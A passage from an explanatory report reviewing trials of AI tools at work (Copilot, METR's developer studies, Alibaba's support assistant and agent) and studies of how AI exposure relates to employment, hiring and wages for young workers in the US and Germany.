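Time in meetings didn't change, even though people used Copilot most in meetings, mainly for summaries. Dillon and colleagues' explanation is that a worker can change how she handles email on her own, but she needs others to agree to shorten a meeting. The median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot.

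Use also depended heavily on the employer. At one firm the workers with Copilot used it in 6.3% of weeks on average, and at another in 75%. The firm people worked for explained more than twice as much of the variation in use as how they had previously worked. Dillon and colleagues suspect that firms differed in training and management, which they couldn't observe. The trial didn't measure productivity, because the logs recorded how long people spent on email but not the quality of their replies.

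In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI can stand in for a colleague. Their working paper covers 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, and the journal version, published in June 2026, covers 791. Participants spent a day developing a product idea for a real problem in their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to work alone or in a pair, and with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

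People working alone with AI produced proposals as good as those of pairs without it. In *The Surprising Benefits of 'Cooperative' AI*, Orrell reports that the gain for individuals was 0.37 standard deviations. Without AI, researchers leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards commercial ones, while people with AI wrote more balanced proposals whatever their background. The gain came from better ideas, and AI did little to help people pick the best one.

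The experiment doesn't show that the company could halve its teams. Independent evaluators rated written proposals after one day's work, the stage where a language model's broad knowledge is most useful. Developing the product takes months more, and somebody has to find out whether the formula works and whether a factory can make it at the intended price.

### Experienced programmers

Trials of AI coding tools have often measured productivity by counting completed tasks. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, in which those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that such counts can rise without anyone getting more done, for example if developers split one change into two.

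Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced developers list a total of 246 real tasks, then randomly chose the tasks on which each developer could use AI. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

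Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of almost 40%.

The sample was small, and the margin of error runs from 2% to 39% longer. The setting was also unusually hard for AI because the developers knew the code better than any assistant could, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues say their result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings or that later models won't speed up the same people. The most lasting finding is that people misjudge their own speed, in this case by about 40 percentage points.

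In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both margins of error include zero. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated from the same data that AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially.

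METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If she holds back those three, the measured saving would be 10%, although AI would cut her total time for all ten by 31%.

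Other problems bias the results in different directions. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some participants for reasons unrelated to AI. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken. METR is now considering shorter trials with higher pay, as well as methods that don't ask people to give up AI.

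### An assistant and an agent in customer service

Two trials at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba show that AI's effects depend heavily on which part of a job it is used for. In early 2024 the company gave an assistant to a random half of 5,940 support workers, all with less than a year in the job. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, and workers could send, edit or ignore its text. Ni, Wang and colleagues analysed about 2.56 million of the workers' chats in *Generative AI in Action* (2026).

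Access to the assistant shortened the average chat by 1.1%. Workers used its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and those chats were about 4% shorter. Both figures are far below the 15% that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found. The assistant helped at the start of the chat, when workers spent about 36 seconds of a nearly eight-minute chat establishing the problem, so a 7.9% cut in that stage saved only about three seconds. The company also had standard procedures, so an assistant had less to teach its workers than in the earlier study, where workers handled longer technical problems.

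Customers gave slightly higher ratings to workers with access to the AI assistant, but they were just as likely as other workers' customers to come back within three days about the same problem.

In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that runs support chats itself. In August 2024, Alibaba gave it to 302 randomly chosen support workers out of 647. The agent handled only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats. A worker supervised and could take over, and a monitoring program alerted the worker if the chat seemed to be failing.

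Chats of the kind the agent could take were 16.8% shorter than the control group's, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. These averages combine chats with four different outcomes. The table compares the chats in each outcome group with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

| What happened in the chat | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customer rating |
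|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| The program flagged a problem beyond the agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change |
| The program flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |

When the agent finished a chat alone, customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's manner. Workers who took over after an alert about a frustrated customer wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers, perhaps because they thought the chat was already lost. Workers who stepped in unprompted usually did so earlier and limited the damage.

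These comparisons are less reliable than the trial's overall result because the chats that failed weren't chosen at random. Wang and colleagues matched chats on 12 characteristics, such as the customer's history and the type of problem, but these can't fully predict which customers will lose their temper. The group with frustrated customers probably includes more difficult customers than the matched chats do.

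The agent finished about 2% of all chats alone (35% of 5.8%), so the trial provides little evidence about support centres that give most of their work to AI. Chat length is also a poor measure of labour, because a supervisor can serve someone else while the agent handles a conversation. Wang and colleagues found that workers with the agent switched away from their remaining chats less often, finished them 1.8% faster and got ratings 0.09 points higher.

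### Who gains most

Most trials find larger gains for weaker or less experienced workers, but they usually study people employers have already selected. Cruces and colleagues wanted a wider range of people, so they recruited 1,174 Argentine adults through survey panels in late 2025. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss and several documents, then wrote a reply explaining a business problem and proposing a solution. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4.1.

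Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less-educated group. AI raised the less-educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the better-educated group's by 0.834, which narrowed the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139. On a short follow-up test without AI, the gap between the better-educated and less-educated people who had used AI was 0.200.

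The task took about 20 minutes and needed no knowledge of any particular firm. It was suited to testing general education but left out much of what an experienced office worker knows. The trial couldn't measure, for example, the advantage a graduate has after ten years with the same clients.

In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) compared product designers with product managers in a test of Figma Make, which produces designs from written instructions. The researchers work for Figma, the design software company that makes the tool, but an outside research firm recruited the 50 product designers and 50 product managers and supervised the sessions. Participants made three changes to a social media app, such as adding a comments panel that opens when someone clicks an icon.

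People with Figma Make finished about 20% faster, and product managers accounted for most of the gain. Their total time fell by 35%, and the share of them who built the comments panel rose by 38 percentage points. Designers clearly saved time only on that panel, the hardest task.

The timings cover only people who finished. The tool enabled more managers to finish, which probably added slower people to the group with AI, so the true time saving may be larger than measured. However, the control group edited by hand, whereas most designers now use AI of some kind every week, so a firm that bought the tool might gain less than the trial suggests. If managers start to make simple changes themselves, designers will get fewer requests. A trial would record this as higher productivity for managers but could not measure the effect on designers' jobs.

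Studies differ on whether AI helps stronger workers. In the Alibaba assistant trial, the newcomers with the best previous ratings got lower ratings with AI, and their customers came back more often. These newcomers spent longer away from each chat and answered more slowly, which suggests that the tool disrupted routines that had worked. But Cruces and colleagues cite a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, in which AI business advice helped those who were already doing well and hurt those who weren't, and an analysis of more than 160,000 software developers that found gains only among the experienced.

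A plausible reason for the split is that some tasks require more judgment from the user than others. A novice in customer support can send a good suggested reply unchanged, but an entrepreneur who receives ten suggestions has to know which one suits her shop, and the tool can't help her much with that. The Boston Consulting Group case also fits this explanation, because the spreadsheet data alone suggested the wrong brand.

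How much more novices gain from AI also depends on how researchers calculate it. Among the consultants with GPT-4, the weaker half improved by 43% and the stronger half by 17%, but those figures are gains over each half's own scores on an earlier task. People who did unusually badly the first time would tend to improve even without AI. The Alibaba and Argentine results don't have this problem, because they come from comparing people with and without AI who started at the same level.

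### How far the tools have improved

Most of these trials tested tools that their makers have since replaced. The table sets each tool beside what newer ones can do.

| Trial | Tool | What newer tools can do |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Assistant built on GPT-3, 2020–21 | Hold the conversation and act on the request |
| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT, early 2023 | Produce finished spreadsheets and reports |
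| Boston Consulting Group | GPT-4, April 2023 | Match or beat professionals on most of GDPval's assignments |
| Dillon and colleagues | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2023–24 | Fill in forms, update records and organise a calendar |
| Ni and colleagues | Alibaba's assistant, early 2024 | Hold the conversation, as Alibaba's own agent did by August |
| Becker and colleagues | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | Work through long coding tasks while the developer does something else |
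| Cruces and colleagues | GPT-4.1, late 2025 | Research and write a whole reply from the source files |
| Stewart and colleagues | Figma Make, 2026 | Little more, as the trial is recent |

AI has improved a lot since 2025 alone, as the rising scores on the Remote Labor Index showed. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to the public code of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, made between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced developer would have needed for each change without AI. By their estimates, on a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, that person's changes would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. The estimates overstate the time saved if developers made some changes only because AI made them easy.

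A trial with an old model is a poor guide to how much time AI saves now. Its findings about people and organisations should last longer. Even with a better model, colleagues still have to agree to cancel a meeting, and a firm won't benefit from an improved Copilot if nobody there uses it. It is harder to predict whether novices will keep gaining more than experienced workers. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers in which better AI can first narrow the gap between workers and then widen it, or the reverse, depending on which skills remain scarce.

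### Whether saved time becomes output

An office worker who finishes a report an hour early can write another report, improve the first, do something less important or take a break. Only some of these would show up in her employer's results.

For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Those who had used AI for work in the past week said it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including non-users, the average saving was 1.4%. About half of the users saved little or no time, while a small group saved more than a fifth of their working time.

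Suh and Oh also asked users to rate their current output, counting their output before AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so people who saved more time did not tend to produce more. Suh and Oh conclude that workers take most of the gain as leisure during working hours. They also found that people who saved time were more satisfied even when their output stayed flat.

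If a worker does the same work in 3.8% less time, her output per hour of actual work rises by about 4%. But if she is still paid for 40 hours, her output per paid hour doesn't change, so the time she saves wouldn't show up in her employer's measurements or in official productivity figures.

The survey only partly supports this conclusion. The correlation would also be near zero if AI raised everyone's output by the same amount, regardless of how much time they saved. Errors in people's answers also weaken correlations, and these answers look noisy. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, and about 40% of those blamed unfamiliarity with AI. Becker and colleagues showed that people can't reliably judge how much time AI saves them, and output is at least as hard to judge.

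Dillon and colleagues found a similar pattern in usage logs, which don't depend on workers' memory. Copilot users probably finished their documents 5% to 25% faster, but they didn't write significantly more of them. They also gained about four hours a week of longer uninterrupted stretches, partly by handling email in blocks. The logs don't record how they used those hours, so they may have spent some of the time improving their work.

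Saved time can also go into work that is worth less. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of the increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. She reports a large speedup because the dashboard would have taken far longer without AI, but the project hardly needed one.

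Even the value figures are probably too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of those invited by email replied, and METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

How employers pay and manage their workers probably determines much of what happens to the time AI saves. Alibaba paid its support workers for each chat and multiplied that payment by a bonus based on the quality of the chats they handled themselves. This gave them a reason to put spare attention into their other customers, and those customers gave higher ratings. A salaried analyst who finishes an hour and a half early has no such incentive, and her manager can't give her more work if he doesn't know she has finished.

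## Comparisons of employment in more and less exposed occupations

If AI lets analysts finish five days' work in four, their employer may decide not to replace the next one who leaves. Trials end too soon to record such decisions, so economists look for their effects in payroll, survey and unemployment records. They sort occupations by exposure to AI and check whether employment in the more exposed ones has fallen relative to the less exposed ones.

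### How the comparison works

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, the method that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond applied to support workers. With E for employment in the more exposed occupations and U for employment in the less exposed ones, the estimate is:

(E after − E before) − (U after − U before)

Suppose a more exposed group and a less exposed group each start with 100 workers, and three years later they have 95 and 105, respectively. The estimated effect of exposure is −5 − 5, or −10 workers. Subtracting the change in the less exposed group removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as general economic growth.

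The result measures AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers check how employment in the two groups changed in earlier years. A gap that was already opening before the event is called a pre-trend. If the exposed group had been losing three workers a year relative to the other group before ChatGPT came out, that trend alone would account for nine of the ten.

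This method is hard to apply to AI. Most studies compare employment before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, but few employers had changed anything by then, and the tools have kept improving. People who can't get a job in an exposed occupation may also find one in a less exposed occupation. In the example, the two groups together have 200 workers both before and after, and five people moving from the more exposed group to the less exposed one would produce the whole estimate of −10, so the method measures how employment has shifted between occupations rather than how many jobs have been lost.

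### The payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), is the best-known comparison. They first published it in August 2025 and updated it a year later. The title refers to the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas, because the researchers suspect that AI is affecting young workers first.

Their data come from ADP, which runs payroll for employers of more than 26 million Americans. The main sample follows firms in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gives between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They also used a second sample, going back to January 2018, to look for pre-trends. They assigned workers to occupations by job title. Where a title was missing, as it was for roughly 30% of the sample, they used the same worker's title from another month if there was one. They then sorted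 the occupations into exposure quintiles, using GPT-4's half-credit scores from the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. ADP is a corporate supporter of the Stanford laboratory that did the work and has the right to review the paper to prevent the release of confidential information.

Total employment in the payroll sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed quintile grew by about 4%, so the records show no general collapse in exposed jobs.

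Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

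The 19% is the fall in employment in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, not the share of jobs that disappeared. The two most exposed quintiles had about 57% of employment at ages 22 to 25 in November 2022, so an 11% fall there removed about 6% of the age group's jobs. A 10% rise in the remaining 43% added back about 4%. Total employment in the age group fell by 1.9%, while employment in every older age group grew.

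The gap has widened since the first version of the study. By the same calculation, it was 15% in July 2025. The figures of 13% and 16% that circulated in 2025 aren't comparable with the 19% because they came from a different method, which adjusted for shocks to individual firms.

### Fewer hires, more automating use

Young people's employment in an occupation can fall because employers dismiss more of them or because they hire fewer. A group aged 22 to 25 loses about a quarter of its members every year because people turn 26. An employer with 100 workers in this group and nobody younger has to hire 25 a year to keep the number level, even if no one quits. If it hires 20, it has 95 a year later without having dismissed anyone.

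Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that reduced hiring, rather than dismissals, explains the weaker employment of young workers in exposed occupations. Hiring and separations (people leaving a firm for any reason) have both fallen since 2022 across all ages and exposure levels. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed one, whereas widespread dismissals would have produced the opposite pattern. Hiring fell further in the exposed occupations. However, they also cite a California study in which Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees.

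A labour market in which firms hire and fire little would by itself hurt people entering office work. Exposed jobs often require a degree, so most people start them at 22 or later, and the number of young workers in them depends heavily on new hiring. The Stanford data are evidence against this being the full explanation, because a similar gap between more and less exposed occupations appears in jobs that don't require a degree and, less clearly, among workers aged 18 to 21.

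The researchers also tested whether the kind of AI use matters, using Anthropic's records of the shares of automating and complementary use in each occupation. They estimated the effect of each while holding the other, and total use, constant. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automating use. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers in their forties. More complementary use was associated with no significant difference in growth for young workers and with slightly faster growth, about 2 points, at ages 41 to 49.

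This is the most specific evidence that AI is involved, because it is hard to see why high interest rates would reduce employment in jobs where AI automates tasks but not in jobs where it assists with them. But the usage records date from 2025 and 2026, after the decline had begun, so some employers may have automated junior work because they had already stopped hiring juniors. Whether a task is labeled automated or assisted also depends partly on which Anthropic product people use.

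The pattern by type of knowledge is weaker. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, as one would expect if AI competes with beginners, but this difference disappears after controlling for education. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, even after controlling for education.

### What happens when education is taken into account

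Exposed occupations differ from the others in many ways, and any of these factors could explain the gap. To control for a factor, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that are alike in that respect. The table gives the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25. Because it compares only those two fifths, its numbers differ slightly from the 19%.

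| What the comparison holds constant | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work, from job advertisements | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Controlling for education cuts the estimate by at least half, leaving a gap of about 8 or 9 points in the longer sample. With all three controls, the margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 19 points to a rise of 3, so the effect could be large or zero.

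The comparison is difficult partly because there are hardly any low-exposure graduate jobs to set against the high-exposure ones. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed quintile.

The researchers see two ways to read the result. If pandemic schooling left recent graduates less well prepared, or if demand for graduates fell for some other reason, the control removes a distortion and the smaller figure is the better estimate. If AI replaces what colleges teach, a degree is a sign of exposure, and the control removes part of AI's own effect. They treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

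Splitting the occupations by education gives mixed evidence. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of workers up to age 30 grew in the least exposed occupations and shrank in the most exposed. Worse-prepared graduates can't explain that difference. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell at all levels of exposure, with only a small difference between more and less exposed occupations. This second result fits poorly with the AI explanation, because accountants and programmers should have done clearly worse than graduates in less exposed work.

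Lambert and Schindler found that taking remote work into account greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Doing so had a smaller effect in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found a link. They attribute the difference to the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and defined juniors by the seniority of the role, while the payroll study defines them by age.

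### Whether the payroll sample represents the country

ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, and the sample has too many manufacturers and wholesalers and too few shops and restaurants. The researchers compared the payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the survey, which is within the margin of error. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights responses may explain some of the difference, but the survey's gap is still below 5 points without weights.

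The two sources agree much better on office work. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing better than the rest. The payroll figures are therefore more trustworthy for banks, law firms and software companies than for the whole economy.

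Government employment records give some support. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses records that sort workers by age and industry. According to the Stanford researchers, these records show a consistent pattern among young workers in exposed industries, with fewer people entering junior jobs and interest rates playing only a small role. The records cover the country far better than one payroll company's data can. But industry is a rough measure of exposure, because a bank's figures combine programmers with tellers and security guards. Tucker, too, finds that exposed and less exposed groups were already following different trends before ChatGPT.

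### Unemployment claims that rose before ChatGPT

The strongest challenge concerns timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025, which list each claimant's last occupation in one of 22 broad groups. Dividing the number of claimants from a group by the number of people employed in it gives a rough probability that a worker in that group is claiming benefits.

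Exposed groups usually have much less unemployment than less exposed groups. A computer specialist is less likely to claim unemployment benefits than a construction worker, and this gap widened in 2020 and 2021, when office staff could work from home. It began to shrink sharply in early 2022, and in some quarters from 2023 to 2025 it disappeared. The rise in claims among exposed workers therefore started months before ChatGPT's release and levelled off in the quarters after it. If AI were the cause, claims should have kept rising as more firms adopted it.

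The advantage shrank as the federal funds rate, the interest rate set by the US central bank, rose from March 2022. Frank and colleagues ran the usual comparison, with November 2022 as the starting date, and found a large effect of AI exposure. The effect became insignificant when they allowed exposed groups to respond differently to interest rates. A researcher who ignored the rate rises would therefore have attributed to AI a change that began eight months before November 2022.

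Other events affected the same occupations at about the same time. Software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. From 2022, American firms also had to spread the tax deduction for software development over five years instead of taking it at once, which made programmers more expensive to employ. Frank and colleagues don't claim to know which cause mattered most. They considered GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers that went on general sale in June 2022, but it can't explain the rise in claims among office administrators and engineers.

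Claims records miss many new graduates, because someone who has never had a job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore used about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles supplied by the data company Revelio Labs. They compared each graduating class's share of the most exposed jobs started in a given month with its share of all jobs started that month. If the class of 2022 filled 20% of all new jobs but 18% of the most exposed ones, its gap would be (18 − 20)/20, or −10%.

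Graduates in the classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly the same pattern, taking more than their share of exposed jobs in the first months after graduation. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took fewer exposed jobs, and this gap appeared before ChatGPT existed. They also got fewer well-paid jobs in general. Frank and colleagues conclude that the job market for new graduates weakened broadly, and they find that graduates whose courses covered more exposed tasks fared slightly better than others.

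When the researchers counted only jobs that started within a year of graduation, 2023 graduates who went into exposed jobs had found work faster than their classmates, as in earlier years. Without that limit, 2023 and 2024 graduates in exposed jobs seemed to take longer than their classmates. That comparison can mislead because the job records stopped in December 2024, so the researchers had followed the recent classes for less time than the older ones.

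### The reply to the timing argument

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that there were pre-trends. In their longer sample, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 or so took relative employment well below its 2018–19 level, which a return to normal alone would not explain.

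The gap also outlasted the rise in interest rates, and kept widening through the middle of 2026, after rates had levelled off and then come down. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the estimate, as the table shows, and the most sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this control. It relies on how occupations reacted to rate changes before 2020, mainly in industries that make goods, and may not capture how expensive borrowing affected software firms in 2022.

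The gap for young workers is much the same when computer occupations are excluded and only slightly smaller when technology firms are excluded, which suggests that neither the hiring correction nor the tax change fully explains it. The fall was steepest in states where people use Claude most, at about 19% for the most exposed quintile, though those states may differ in other ways. Employment of the youngest workers also fell when the researchers compared more and less exposed jobs within the same company, but this evidence is less reliable. The precision of the estimates varied between samples, and they changed more than the other results when the researchers revised their data processing.

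Critics offer explanations other than AI. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring or remote work. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cited by Frank and colleagues, found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell at about the same rate. If AI were replacing beginners first, junior advertisements would probably have fallen faster.

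The two main studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Benefit claims mostly record people losing jobs, and the payroll study also finds that dismissals haven't risen. The claims data do show that something other than AI began the deterioration, which makes any estimate that starts in November 2022 suspect. They are much less informative about whether AI has since made it harder for a 23-year-old to get hired, and they end in October 2025. Frank and colleagues think that separating the explanations will require records of which firms use AI. ADP's data can't be used for this because the company removes its clients' names.

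### Unemployment among graduates

If employers are hiring fewer beginners, some of the people they would have hired should appear as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic looked for them in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30% with none. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment in the exposed group has risen slightly relative to the unexposed group, but the difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

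They estimate that their method could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about one percentage point. It would therefore detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", with unemployment in the exposed group doubling from 3% to 6%, and this hasn't happened. The method could miss a rise of half a point.

Among people aged 22 to 25, unemployment in exposed occupations was also flat, but hiring fell. About 2% of young people started a job in an unexposed occupation in an average month, and that rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations dropped by about half a percentage point from 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, young people's rate of entry into exposed jobs was 14% lower than in 2022, a drop that is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 had no such drop.

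Hiring can fall without unemployment rising. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in, so a graduate looking for a first job as an analyst is left out of the comparison. Others who aren't hired may stay in their current job, go back to university or take a different kind of work.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) avoids part of this problem by counting all graduates aged 22 to 25 who have left education, whatever job they want. It focuses on June, July and August, when a new class enters the labour market and unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The summer of 2026 was a good test because AI had become much more common in offices.

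The researchers found no abnormal unemployment among young graduates. The rate rose in June and then started to fall, as in other years, and it did not increase significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. They then added the "sidelined unemployed", who say they want a job but aren't officially counted as unemployed because they haven't looked for one in the past four weeks. This raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but the broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either. Unemployment was somewhat related to whether an occupation allows remote work.

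This is evidence against the claim that AI would leave the class of 2026 without work, but it conflicts with the payroll study less than it first appears to. Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the four summers before it, so a problem that had been growing since 2023 would already be in the baseline. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and is selling phones also counts as employed in their data. In the payroll study, young people's jobs grew by 10% in less exposed occupations. If graduates who would have become analysts took those jobs, both studies could be right, and whether those graduates are worse off would depend on the jobs' pay and prospects.

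### Germany

German studies, which use different records and a different labour market, also find that any effect is among the young. In November 2026 the ifo Institute in Munich started an early-warning indicator that compares employment and hiring by age in 140 occupations. According to its *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026), young people's employment is falling in the highly exposed occupations, while employment overall is stable. In the summary of the institute's working paper *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), ifo president Clemens Fuest says "We see no sign so far of broad job losses due to AI", but adds that people starting out are the first to feel the change.

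*KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026), from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency (IAB), finds that full-time employment since 2022 has grown faster in exposed occupations than in others, by almost 6 percentage points at ages 30 to 39 and about 5 at ages 40 to 64. Among workers aged 20 to 29, full-time employment fell by 1.2 points more in exposed occupations than in others. That relationship isn't statistically significant, though it has strengthened over time.

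The weak German economy mattered more. Young people's employment in occupations tied to struggling industries fell by 4.2% between 2022 and 2025. The IAB also found the clearest warning signs in manufacturing and in occupations that don't require a degree, even though those occupations are less exposed on average. This differs from the common picture of graduates shut out of office jobs and resembles the American result for occupations with few graduates.

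Employers seldom give AI as a reason for not hiring. In a survey by the ifo Institut and the job site Stepstone, reported in *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026), 29% of German human resources managers said they were not hiring anyone new to the workforce. Only 4% of those managers, or about 1% of all the managers surveyed, gave AI and automation as a reason. These answers probably understate the effect, because a manager whose experienced staff get more done with AI may just think she has no vacancy to fill.

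### Wages

Firms could also respond to AI by changing pay, but studies of pay disagree. In the payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed workers of any age, and no clear link between exposure and the starting pay of young new hires. They suggest that salaries may be slow to change, or that AI may push pay both up and down, with the effects cancelling out in the short run. Base salaries leave out bonuses, commission and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

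*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), by contrast, finds that pay fell in more exposed occupations with no detectable change in employment. It compares occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with those at the 10th, in industries such as finance, information and professional services. By 2025, the median hourly wage in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 4.9% relative to the less exposed ones, according to official figures. By 2026, the relative fall was 8.7% in advertised wages and 10.8% in starting wages, which respond faster than the pay of existing employees.

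The fall was largest in junior positions, whatever the worker's age. Exposed workers also became much less likely to move straight to another job, which Azar and colleagues take as a sign of fewer good alternatives and less bargaining power. The official data are more solid evidence than the starting wages, which Revelio Labs estimates from advertisements, visa applications and self-reported pay. Any error in those estimates that differs between exposed and other jobs would bias the result.

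Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, also found a wage effect. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, they used Anthropic's usage data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found a 6.7% decline in what they call real wage growth in highly exposed occupations, again with no detectable effect on employment. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary, so the figure appears to describe the level of pay, not its growth rate.

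They find that the loss falls mainly on the lowest paid, with a 24.3% decline for service workers and no significant effect for top earners. A drop of almost a quarter in a few years, without any change in employment, would be extraordinary, and low-paid service work is the part of the economy where people use Claude least. Something else that affected those occupations after 2022 seems a more likely cause. Slok also disputes that there is an AI jobs crisis. According to Fortune, he attributes young people's difficulties to a market in which firms hire and fire very little.

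The conflicting findings on pay affect how to read the employment figures. Falling wages for junior office work would give employers a reason to hire more beginners, which would hide part of any loss of demand. If pay hasn't changed, the drop in hiring reflects the fall in demand more fully. Frank and colleagues also cite an American survey that found small positive wage effects, so even the direction of the effect on pay is in dispute.

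### Customer service

Customer service is a good place to look for job losses because AI has been used there longest. Some support workers had an AI assistant as early as 2020, and only programmers score higher on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young people's employment has fallen substantially in occupations such as customer support and software development.

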